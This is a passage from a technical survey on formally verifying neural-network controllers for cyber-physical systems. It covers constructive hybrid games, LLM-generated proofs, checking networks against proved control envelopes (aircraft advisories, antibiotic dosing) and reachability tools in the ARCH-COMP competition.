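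Bohrer and Platzer also define a function that plays a winning strategy for one player against a winning strategy for the other. It returns the final state and a proof that both players have reached their goals in that state. The two players therefore cannot both have winning strategies for contradictory goals.

### The braking car, line by line

*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) introduced Kaisar, a language and checker for CdGL proofs, which had previously been done only with pencil and paper. A Kaisar proof looks like a program with claims written between its statements. One example in the paper is a car whose controller accepts an outside proposal if the proposal is safe and brakes otherwise. The version below uses the same structure. J is the invariant from the previous section (v ≥ 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B)), and G is that section's "safe"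 condition, which requires d to be at least a certain threshold.

| Line | Proof | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assume that J holds at the start. | Start only if J holds. |
| 2 | Use J as the invariant: assume it at the start of a round. | Repeat: |
| 3 | Let p be any number. | Read d, v and the policy's proposal p. |
| 4 | Split into two cases: G holds and −B ≤ p ≤ A, or braking is needed. | If G holds and −B ≤ p ≤ A, |
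| 5 | In the first case, p is a suitable acceleration. | set a := p; |
| 6 | In the second case, −B is a suitable acceleration. | otherwise set a := −B. |
| 7 | J holds after any motion of length at most T. | Hold a until the next reading. |
| 8 | J implies d ≥ 0. | (No code) |

The previous section proved line 7 for both choices of a. The proof assumes nothing about p, so the policy can be a neural network of any quality. A different proof of the same theorem gives a different controller. In Bohrer and Platzer's own version, the branch condition tests whether the car could still stop after T seconds at the proposed acceleration. This permits more than G does. A proof that used −B in every round would also be valid, but its controller would never let the car accelerate, so an engineer who wants the car to reach a destination must include that requirement in the theorem.

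### Comparing real numbers

Line 4 compares d with the threshold. No program can compare real numbers exactly in every case, but a constructive proof can use a weaker test whose two outcomes overlap. For any ε > 0, a program can establish either f > g or f < g + ε. It computes a fraction q within ε/3 of f − g. If q is greater than ε/2, then f − g is at least ε/6, so f > g. Otherwise f − g is at most 5ε/6, so f < g + ε.

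For the car, f is the distance d and g is the threshold in G. If the program establishes f > g, the controller may accept the proposal. If it establishes only f < g + ε, the controller brakes. When d is less than ε above the threshold, either result is possible, which is harmless because braking is always safe. With ε set to one centimetre, the car may brake up to a centimetre too early, but it never accelerates once d has reached the threshold.

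Exact goals are more difficult. In *Constructive Hybrid Games*, Bohrer and Platzer consider a car that starts at rest at x = 0 and must stop exactly at x = g without ever passing it. The environment ends each round at a time of its choice between T/2 and T. (Without the lower limit, it could keep shortening the rounds so that the car never arrived.) One option is to settle for stopping within ε of the goal. They avoid this by using minima and maxima, which a program can compute to any accuracy without deciding which of two numbers is larger. With C = min(A, B), their strategy keeps the speed at or below

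min(√(2Cx), √(2C(g − x)))

The first root is the speed the car reaches by accelerating from rest over x metres, and the second is the highest speed from which it can still stop in the distance left. A lower bound on speed guarantees minimum progress in every round, and the proof then establishes that the car arrives exactly at its target.

Nobody knows whether constructive real arithmetic is decidable, so Kaisar cannot pass every remaining arithmetic formula to a standard solver. It first checks that the formula belongs to a class for which constructive and classical truth agree, and then calls Mathematica. The trusted base therefore includes Mathematica, a commercial program.

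### Turning the game back into an ordinary system

Tools for ordinary hybrid systems, in which nobody plays against the environment, are much more mature than tools for games. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, show how to convert a game into such a system once there is a proof that the controller can win. Their method replaces each of the controller's choices with the one made in the proof and leaves the environment's choices open. In the robot game, the two separate choices of acceleration become

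(WALL·E := 1; EVE := 1) ∪ (WALL·E := −1; EVE := −1)

so that WALL·E still chooses freely and EVE has no decision left.

They prove three theorems about the result:

- It is an ordinary hybrid system, with no change of player anywhere in it.
- It has the property that the controller was proved able to achieve in the game.
- It refines the game, meaning that if any other property holds of the system, the controller can achieve that property in the game as well.

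All three theorems are needed to rule out useless conversions. A program that always fails its first test would have every safety property but would not implement the strategy. A conversion that returned the game unchanged would satisfy the second and third theorems but not the first.

For the braking car, the conversion produces the controller in the table followed by the equations of motion. Where the two cases overlap, the system may take either branch, and the safety property covers both. If the proof used only an invariant of the motion, the converted system is less strict than the original equations and allows any motion that satisfies the invariant. This makes it a better basis for monitoring a real vehicle, which never follows the equations exactly.

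The theorems were proved on paper and do not cover games whose tests contain games, although Bohrer and Platzer knew of no practical need for those. Kaisar automates a related check, in which it tries to confirm that a strategy written by an engineer is a legitimate way to play a given game. The check always finishes, but it may fail to recognise a correct strategy.

### Searching for a strategy or proving one

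No algorithm can find a winning strategy for every hybrid game that has one. Fully automatic tools therefore either accept only restricted classes of games, such as those with linear dynamics, or sometimes fail. The 2025 envelope tool by Kabra and colleagues, for example, guesses loop invariants and sometimes fails. With CdGL, the user supplies a proof instead. This works for every game for which somebody can find a constructive proof, including games with nonlinear equations and no time limit, but finding one can take an expert days.

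Another difference is that a proof yields one strategy, whereas an envelope permits many. This difference can be small, as in the braking car example, where the one strategy is to follow the policy whenever that is safe.

### Proofs written by a language model

Language models can now write proofs about hybrid games, so the human effort may soon matter less. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) connects OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The model first analyses which player controls what, then writes a proof script for KeYmaera X to run. If the proof fails, the model summarises what the attempt showed and tries again. The user has to trust KeYmaera X and the arithmetic solver it calls, but not the model.

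They tried five problems that KeYmaera X could not prove automatically:

- keeping predator and prey populations above minimum levels
- stopping a train that has air brakes
- limiting the temperature of a chemical reaction
- meeting a heat-absorption quota in a nuclear plant's coolant system
- keeping the summed positions of two coupled oscillators below a limit

GPT-5 proved all five, for $6 to $16 each in model calls. When the researchers gave it the full record of earlier attempts instead of a summary, it proved only two. A human expert had reportedly needed three days for the coolant problem, an ordinary hybrid system with no opponent. The model's runs on it took about an hour and a half in total.

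The population proof shows how a strategy can be read from such a script. Prey x and predators y follow

x′ = k₁x − k₂xy, y′ = k₃xy − k₄y

A forest department can add animals at intervals but cannot remove any, and the environment determines how long each interval lasts. Both rates of change are zero when the prey population x is k₄/k₃ and the predator population y is k₁/k₂. The model treats populations as real numbers, and its 49-line script gives k₄/k₃ − x as the number of prey to add and k₁/k₂ − y as the number of predators. The invariant keeps both populations between their minimum and the equilibrium, so the number of animals to add is never negative. The department brings the populations to equilibrium in the first round and adds nothing afterwards.

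These witnesses are simple formulas that a computer can evaluate. But the proofs are in dGL, which is classical, so a successful proof is not guaranteed to contain a usable strategy. CdGL would provide that guarantee, but no AI-written CdGL proofs appear to have been published yet.

Kabra and colleagues also used GPT-5 to construct envelopes for the same problems, leaving it to work out some starting conditions. It succeeded on four of the five within a budget of $10 per problem, while their 2025 tool solved none. When they removed the initial planning step, it produced three verified envelopes, but one implemented a different strategy from the one they had requested.

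## Checking a trained network against a proved set of safe actions

Before deploying a trained network, engineers can try to prove that in every state the system can reach, the network picks an action the control envelope permits. If they succeed, the envelope's safety proof applies to the network too.

### Splitting the proof in two

In the notation W(S(N)), for a network N inside software S inside a physical world W, the goal is to prove a safety property Φ of the whole. A direct proof would have to deal with the equations of motion and thousands of weights at once. Daggitt and colleagues instead look for a condition ψ on the network alone and prove two statements:

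ψ(N)

for every function f, if ψ(f) holds, then Φ(W(S(f))) holds

The statement about every f does not depend on the network, so it remains true when someone retrains the network, and a theorem prover can handle it with ordinary mathematics, including induction over unlimited time. The statement ψ(N) concerns a single pass through the network for every input in some region. Because it involves no motion or time, it is the kind of property that network verifiers can check.

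The condition must be strict enough to imply safety but loose enough for a good network to meet. A network that fails the condition may still be safe, for example because the inputs on which it fails never occur in operation.

### The cross-wind car

The car that steers along a straight road in a crosswind is simple enough to derive ψ by hand. Let p be its distance from the middle of the road, v its sideways velocity, w the wind speed and s the latest sensor reading. One time step changes them as follows:

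w⁺ = w + g, with |g| ≤ 1
p⁺ = p + v + w⁺
s⁺ = p⁺ + e⁺, with |e⁺| ≤ 0.25
v⁺ = v + N(s⁺, s)

The network receives the new reading and the previous one, and returns a change in velocity. The car must stay within 3 units of the middle.

In the step just completed, the car moved sideways by p⁺ − p. If the network returned zero and the wind did not shift, the car would move by the same amount again and end up at 2p⁺ − p. To bring it back to the middle, the network should therefore return −2p⁺ + p. It has only the readings to go on, so the target becomes −2x₀ + x₁, where x₀ is the new reading and x₁ the previous one. The condition ψ allows the network to miss this target by a limited amount:

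|N(x₀, x₁) − (−2x₀ + x₁)| < 1.25 whenever |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25

To see why 1.25 is enough, call the miss δ and compute the position one step later. It is 2p⁺ − p + N(s⁺, s) + g⁺, where g⁺ is the next shift in the wind. Writing each reading as a position plus an error makes the positions cancel, which leaves

p⁺⁺ = −2e⁺ + e + δ + g⁺

The two sensor errors contribute at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, the network less than 1.25 and the wind at most 1, so the car is less than 3 units from the middle. Its next reading is off by at most 0.25, so that reading is below 3.25 and ψ applies again at the next step. The induction can start if the car is at rest in the middle of the road, in still air, with a correct reading. The first shift in the wind then moves the car by at most 1 unit.

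The condition allows a wide range of outputs. If the reading is 1.2 now and was 0.1 before, the target is −2.3, and any output between −3.55 and −1.05 satisfies the condition. A network that hit the target exactly would keep the car within 1.75 units of the middle.

The proof assumes a limit on how fast the wind can change but not on how strong it can become. If the wind keeps getting stronger, the car's own sideways velocity has to increase equally in the other direction. The model sets no limit on that velocity, but a real car would eventually be unable to steer enough to match the wind.

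### From an envelope to a question about the network

For the cross-wind car, a person had to work out the condition ψ. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced VerSAILLE, a method that derives the condition from an envelope already proved safe in dL. VerSAILLE converts the envelope into a formula relating the current state to the chosen action, which is true only if the envelope permits that action. A network verifier then searches for a state inside the invariant where the network's action makes the formula false. If no such state exists, the network takes only permitted actions from within the invariant, so the system never leaves it and is safe for all time.

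A toy example in Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, fits on one line. A car at position p > 0 sets its velocity v directly, holds it for up to T seconds, and must stay at positive positions. The envelope permits v if p + Tv > 0, so the condition on the network is

if p > 0, then p + T·N(p) > 0

For the braking car at 20 m/s, the invariant contains all distances from 40 m upwards, and the envelope permits only full braking below 42.8 m. The search at that speed therefore looks for a distance between 40 and 42.8 m at which the network commands anything other than full braking. Distances below 40 m don't matter because the car never gets that close at 20 m/s. A network with a continuous output is unlikely to command exactly −5 m/s² unless its software clips the output. The envelope that Prebet, Teuber and Platzer use for a highway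 car avoids this difficulty by permitting any deceleration between a guaranteed minimum and the maximum.

To justify the method, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program with the same behavior, and prove that every run of this program that starts within the invariant is also a run of the envelope. The theorem covers most common kinds of network. Their tool handles networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

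Networks learn from a limited range of inputs, so the method lets the engineer restrict each variable to a range by discarding every run that leaves it. The guarantee then has no time limit, but it no longer applies once a variable goes out of range. The engineer has to show separately that this cannot happen, or plan for what happens if it does.

### Polynomial conditions and linear verifiers

The braking car's condition contains the nonlinear term v²/(2B), but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues address this limitation with an algorithm called Mosaic.

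For B = 5 m/s² and speeds between 20 and 30 m/s, the invariant requires d ≥ v²/10. The curve v²/10 never falls below the straight line 5v − 62.5, which touches it at v = 25, so every state in the invariant also satisfies the linear constraint d ≥ 5v − 62.5. If a linear verifier finds no violation in this slightly larger region, there is none in the invariant. But the verifier may report a false violation at a state outside the invariant, such as a car at 20 m/s with 38 m left. This state satisfies the linear constraint, which requires only 37.5 m, but the car needs 40 m to stop.

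Mosaic therefore uses linear constraints to narrow the search and returns to the original polynomials to settle doubtful cases:

1. It adds linear constraints that bound each polynomial constraint from both sides, and keeps the original.
2. It divides the input region into tiles that do not overlap, and attaches to each tile a list of the outputs that would be unsafe there. Each tile is then a question in the format that linear verifiers accept.
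3. A linear verifier examines each tile and returns the regions in which the network's output may be unsafe.
4. Within each of these regions, a ReLU network reduces to one linear formula. Mosaic substitutes that formula into the original polynomial constraints, and an arithmetic solver decides whether a real violation exists.

The tiles greatly reduce the number of cases to check. For one aircraft network, Mosaic needed 19,000 queries, whereas writing out every combination of linear constraints could have produced 39 trillion cases. The substitution in the last step also keeps the solver's problem small, with only as many variables as the network has inputs, regardless of the network's size.

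Because of that last step, Mosaic reports a violation if and only if one exists within the stated ranges. Its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Teuber and colleagues' largest test was on nine networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes them as proof-of-concept implementations of the ACAS X family. There is one network for each advisory that may already be in force. Each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs, or 270 in total, and scores nine possible new advisories. The inputs are the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds and the time until they are closest. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which uses an open-source implementation, reports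 that each network's training grid has 4,053,465 points.

The envelope came from an earlier dL analysis of ACAS X by Jeannin and colleagues. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each advisory prescribes a range of vertical speeds and a minimum acceleration towards that range. An advisory is safe if an aircraft that obeys it will miss the intruder.

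For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will be within 500 feet horizontally in six seconds. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) or more, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity (about 8 feet per second squared). If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that rate and gains 39 feet. It gains another 72 feet in the remaining 2.9 seconds, so it clears the intruder by 111 feet. With only five seconds left, it would gain 86 feet, and the advisory would come too late.

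Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight, altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second for the pilot's own aircraft, and 6 to 40 seconds until the encounter. They checked eight of the nine networks, leaving out the one for "clear of conflict":

| Advisory in force | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
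| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

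In one violation, the aircraft had been told to climb, and the network then told it to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. This led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. The counts don't measure how likely such an event is, because the regions differ in size and some may hardly ever occur in flight. The list is still valuable to an engineer because it is complete within the ranges checked.

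The two positive results do not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, so a network that wrongly gave the all-clear could still pass. They also assume that the intruder flies level. When Teuber and colleagues ran a partial search with climbing and descending intruders, they found violations in both networks that had passed. The level-flight proof for the "do not climb" network needed Mosaic's last step because the linear constraints alone left false violations.

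These results date from 2024. Aviation researchers still use the networks as a test case in 2026, but no proof covering climbing and descending intruders appears to have been published since. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* mentions work that also set the intruder's vertical speed to zero.

The aircraft networks were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified, with 270 ReLUs. Some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only that small changes to a given input do not change the output much. That covers a tiny part of the input space, while an envelope check has to cover all of it.

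### When the check fails

In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch suggests several ways to use the violations that a failed check returns. Engineers can retrain the network on them, split the input region and certify the parts that pass, or add a safeguard for the parts that fail.

Teuber and colleagues retrained a cruise-control network with 256 ReLUs. The first version chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and simulations from some of these ended in crashes. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs inside the unsafe regions, and then repeated the process. The resulting network passed the check everywhere except at very small distances (up to 0.08 in the model's units) combined with low relative speeds. An emergency-braking fallback could cover those cases. The final check took about two minutes, and the envelope did not need a new proof.

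In another experiment, they trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed 30,000 evaluation steps without a crash, but verification then found potentially unsafe actions across large parts of the input space. The failures required particular sequences of gusts, which random wind in the simulator almost never produced.

The check can also expose a faulty training environment. Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a published case study of highway driving and found that the simulator did not match its written specification. "Brake" was specified to always slow a moving car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. They trained two new networks with direct control over acceleration, and both failed verification. The checks took 3.6 and 1.9 hours and led to 538 and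 4,852 examples, respectively, of crashes in the simulator's default traffic.

### One specification for both halves

In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X proves the envelope safe, a separate tool checks the network, and a theorem proved on paper connects the two results. Daggitt and colleagues point out that no program checks that the results are compatible. For instance, the proof might use metres while the network takes inputs scaled between 0 and 1.

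Their language, Vehicle, lets the engineer write ψ only once. The Vehicle compiler turns it into a training penalty, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a file for an interactive theorem prover. In 2026 they extended Vehicle, which had supported only the theorem prover Agda, to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the cross-wind car safe in all four.

The theorem prover's file contains the network only as an unspecified function, with ψ as an assumption about it, and doesn't include the weights. Daggitt and colleagues consider importing the network itself impractical. Earlier attempts had trouble with larger networks and supported only three kinds of operation, while the common PyTorch format has about 3,500.

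### A device that doses an antibiotic

Their larger example is a device that administers vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. A network chooses each dose from the current concentration, the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. In the model, a dose D produces the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

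Here the body absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ, and V is the volume of blood. The concentration from one dose peaks at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ), when it equals D·e^(−kₑt*)/V, and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses.

The proof requires the device to wait at least t* between doses. When it gives a new dose, every earlier dose is then past its peak, and the concentration c that they cause together can only fall. If the new dose on its own peaks at no more than C_safe − c, the total stays at or below C_safe until the next dose, when the same reasoning applies. The condition on the network is therefore

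c + N(c, …)·e^(−kₑt*)/V ≤ C_safe

for every c from 0 to C_safe and every combination of the other inputs within clinical ranges. The exponential is a constant for any one patient, so the condition is linear and Marabou can check it. The constant may be irrational, so Marabou works with rounded bounds, which Rocq proves correct.

In the generated Rocq file, kₐ is 4.5, kₑ is 3.5, V is 10 and C_safe is 30. Each unit of dose then adds about 0.0415 to the concentration at its peak. If the concentration is already 20, the network may give at most about 241 units.

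Marabou confirmed the condition for a network with 192 hidden ReLUs, and a Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines shows that this condition guarantees safety for all time. According to Daggitt and colleagues, this was the first such proof in a general-purpose theorem prover for a neural controller in a continuous system. The Rocq proof covers any distinct positive values of kₐ and kₑ, but Marabou checks one set of values at a time, so a patient with different rates needs a new run.

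*Vancomycert* explains that Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities in its queries, so the property had to change to require a total strictly below C_safe and a dose strictly above zero. No network can meet both requirements when c is exactly C_safe. The specification therefore applies the strict bound only up to 99% of C_safe. Above that, it requires the dose to be less than a thousandth of a unit and treats any dose that small as zero. The theorem applies exactly only if the pump's software also treats such doses as zero.

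The theorem rules out an overdose but does not require the treatment to work, so a device that never gave a measurable dose would also satisfy it. The version of the network in *Vancomycert* was trained on 50 simulated patients, and its developers did not evaluate how well it treats infections. The total in the theorem includes only the doses given by the device. It leaves out any drug already in the patient's blood at the start, although that drug affects the choice of the first dose. The same reasoning would extend to this drug, since it only decays.

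### What the proof takes on trust

In all of these results, ψ(N) depends on a verifier's result. Vehicle takes Marabou's result that no violation exists and writes it into the Rocq file as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. If a bug in Marabou makes that result wrong, Rocq's theorem about every function that meets ψ is still true, but it doesn't apply to the network in the device, because that network doesn't meet ψ. VerSAILLE likewise depends on the linear verifier, the arithmetic solver and Mosaic's own code being correct.

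Vehicle's compiler is also part of the trusted base, because it has to give the specification the same meaning in every language. Two generated files printed in the paper by Daggitt and colleagues seem to differ in meaning, although Daggitt and colleagues argue that the language is small enough to make a mismatch unlikely. For the cross-wind car, the Agda file rescales a reading x to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, but the Rocq file omits the brackets and computes x + 4/8. An axiom based on the Rocq formula therefore concerns different network inputs, and Rocq cannot detect this because it has no access to the network or to Marabou's queries.

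Vehicle provides some protection against substituting another network. It stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file, with the verification result, and this hash can be compared with the current file when Agda or Rocq checks the proof. The Isabelle and Imandra versions do not yet have this feature. The software around the network also needs checking. For example, the highway networks output three scores, and the proof assumes that other code correctly turns the highest score into an acceleration.

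Some verifiers can now output proofs of their results. Daggitt and colleagues expect theorem provers will be able to check these proofs, which would replace the assumption about an unspecified function with a theorem about the actual network.

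## Computing every state a network-controlled system can reach

The checks in the previous section rely on a control envelope or another condition already proved sufficient for safety. Without one, an engineer can use reachability analysis, which follows the closed loop of network and plant forward in time from a whole set of starting states, usually for a fixed number of seconds. If none of the states the system can reach in that time is unsafe, the network is safe for that period.

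### One step, repeated

Computing the reachable set exactly is intractable for most nonlinear plants with neural controllers, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) points out. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set of simpler shape that is certain to contain it:

1. Enclose the starting states.
2. Bound the network's outputs over the enclosure.
3. Push the states and outputs through the equations of motion for one sampling period, and enclose the result. If the plant moves continuously, also enclose every state it passes through on the way.
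4. Compare the new enclosures with the unsafe set, then return to step 2.

If no step loses a state, then by induction every enclosure contains all the states the loop can be in at that time. The system is safe over the whole horizon if no enclosure touches the unsafe set. If one does, the tool must return "unknown". Xie and Alanwar (2026) stress in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that this result carries no information, because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose enclosures. To show that a system is unsafe, a tool needs an actual trajectory that enters the unsafe set.

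### How an enclosure grows

The simplest enclosure is a box, with one interval for each variable. The cart from the first section shows what can go wrong with a box. The cart's equations are x⁺ = x + v/2 and v⁺ = v + u/2, with the controller u = −x − 3v/2. Suppose x starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and v between −0.1 and 0.1.

Over this box, u lies between −1.25 and −0.75. Adding half of u to v gives a new velocity between −0.725 and −0.275. But the upper end of that range pairs the cart's highest velocity with the weakest braking, a combination the controller never produces. Substituting the controller's formula for u before computing the range gives v⁺ = −x/2 + v/4, which lies between −0.575 and −0.425, a range one third as wide.

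The table follows the half-width of the range of x, in metres:

| Step | True range | Box, formula substituted | Box, controller bounded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.188 | 0.263 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.234 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.293 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.366 | 1.929 |

The true range soon shrinks because the cart is settling, but the last column roughly doubles at every step. By step 5 the box in that column extends to x = 1.93, so a tool using it could not rule out a collision with a wall at 1.5 m, even though the cart is never beyond 1.15 m at a sampling instant.

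Even with the formula substituted, the box grows by a quarter per step. The loop rotates the set of states while shrinking it, and an upright box around a tilted set has corners containing states the cart cannot reach. The calculation for the next step includes those states, so the box keeps growing. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared two ways of computing the states from which a simulated rover with a neural controller might hit an obstacle. One used the tool NNV, with a box drawn around the set at every step, and the other solved the problem on a fine grid. NNV's set was 1.86 times as large as the grid method's for a horizon of half a second and 3.17 times as large for 2.5 seconds. Grid methods are limited instead by the number of variables.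 With 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables need a million points, and a quadrotor's twelve would need 10²⁴.

### Better shapes

Zonotopes, the sets c + Gλ from the section on envelopes, avoid the wrapping effect when the loop is linear. A linear map A turns the centre into Ac and the generators into AG, which together describe the exact image of the set. For the cart, zonotopes therefore reproduce the "true range" column.

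A network is not linear, but the analysis loses precision only at ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative. If the input z lies between −1 and 3, the output lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. The tool keeps the linear part, 0.75z, and adds one generator for the uncertainty. Such ReLUs may be less common than one would expect. In one benchmark with 500 ReLUs, Akinwande and colleagues found only seven on a first pass. In the small benchmarks they tried, most of the error that mattered came from the plant's equations.

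Many tools handle the plant with Taylor models, the polynomials with error bounds from the section on envelopes. For example, sin x equals x − x³/6 to within 0.0003 for x between −0.5 and 0.5. If x ranges from −2 to 2, the error bound is about a thousand times larger, at 0.27. A wide enclosure therefore makes the next step less accurate, which widens the enclosure further. Polynomial zonotopes also use polynomials to describe the shape of the set. They allow products of the entries of λ, so the set can bend.

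Adding Taylor terms tightens the enclosure of sin x, but it can loosen the enclosure of other functions. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. Its Taylor series around zero converges only for |x| below 0.2, and the degree-10 Taylor enclosure is 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval rather than its centre, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Taylor enclosures have the same problem with sharp sigmoid switches in controllers.

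The general remedy is to split the starting set into pieces and analyse each separately. Smaller pieces give tighter enclosures, but each added variable multiplies the number of pieces. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reduces the computation by also working backwards.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the eighth round of its category for neural controllers, in which four tools ran on the same hardware:

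- CORA encloses both the network and the plant in polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes. It assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of once per sampling period.

Some of the 12 benchmarks had several instances. In the table, ✓ means the tool verified the property, ✗ means it found a violation, and ? means it could not decide. The numbers are computing times in seconds, and a dash means the tool's results table has no entry.

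| Instance | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 0.1 | ✓ 0.5 |
| Oscillating cart, stay in a box | 20 s | ✓ 9.0 | ✓ 2.9 | – | ✓ 65.6 |
| Oscillating cart, reach a goal (tanh) | 5 s | ✓ 2.4 | ✓ 5.9 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.1 |
| Oscillating cart, reach a goal (sigmoid) | 5 s | ✓ 4.7 | ✓ 7.1 | ✓ 0.04 | ✓ 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 10 s | ✓ 8.0 | ✓ 10.5 | – | ✓ 7.1 |
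| Aircraft advisories (8 instances) | 10 s | 3 ✓, 5 ✗ | 3 ✓, 5 ✗ | – | 2 ✓, 2 ✗ |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | ✓ 4.1 | ✓ 0.6 | ✗ 0.03 | ✓ 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 1 s | ? 5.6 | ✓ 67.3 | – | ✓ 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 0.4 s | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | – | ✗ 0.4 |
| Airplane | 2 s | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | – | ✗ 1.9 |
| Attitude control | 3 s | ✓ 5.2 | ✓ 3.2 | ✗ 0.9 | ✓ 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | ✓ 33.4 | ✓ 3,465.8 | – | ? 9.5 |
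| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | ? 95.0 | – | – | ? 7.5 |
| Navigation, standard training | 6 s | ✓ 411.6 | ✓ 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 6 s | ✓ 2.3 | ✓ 22.5 | ✓ 32.6 | ✓ 7.6 |
| Pole on a cart | 10 s | ✓ 227.2 | ? 6.5 | – | – |

CORA and CROWN-Reach each verified 14 instances and found violations in seven. CORA left two undecided, and CROWN-Reach left one. JuliaReach verified 11, found violations in four and left two undecided. JuliaReach could not verify the standard navigation network, which its table omits. CROWN-Reach lists the pole on a cart as "Balancing", apparently an older name.

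Some of these verdicts need qualification. CORA verified the pole on a cart only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. In the aircraft benchmark, the tools considered only one pilot response per step, either the middle or the worst, although the property covers every response the pilot might choose. immrax's verdict on the single pendulum differs from the others because it analysed a system without a sampling period. For attitude control, immrax's table lists a violation, but the accompanying text reports the benchmark as verified.

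The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The verdicts are nearly the same as in the 2025 round, which used the same 12 benchmarks and included NNV as a fifth tool (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The main change was speed. JuliaReach now takes 14 minutes on the "less robust" double pendulum, down from 40.

### Spacecraft docking

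No tool has solved the docking benchmark as posed, although its equations are among the simplest. One spacecraft approaches another that is in orbit. With x and y for its position relative to the target, the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations describe its motion:

x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′ + u₁/m
y″ = −2nx′ + u₂/m

The mass m is 12 kg, n is the rate of the orbit (0.001027 radians per second), and the network sets the thrusts u₁ and u₂ once a second. The network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh units. For 40 seconds, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer:

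√(x′² + y′²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)

It starts with x and y each between 70 and 106 m, and with each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s.

CORA's simulations looked stable, but its enclosure grew too large to determine whether the property held. JuliaReach was not precise enough either. Akinwande and colleagues also ran the benchmark in discrete time, where all four tools that could handle its network, including their own CLIPPER, gave inconclusive results.

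Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear speed limit, the only property of its kind in the competition. The starting velocities also matter, because JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys the same limit once they were halved. At x = y = 70 m the limit is 0.403 m/s, and the original starting set includes a spacecraft already moving at 0.396 m/s, with both velocity components at 0.28 m/s. An error of about 0.005 m/s in each component uses up that margin, and misjudging each thrust by 0.06 newtons for one second is enough to cause it. Halving the velocities makes the margin 28 times larger.

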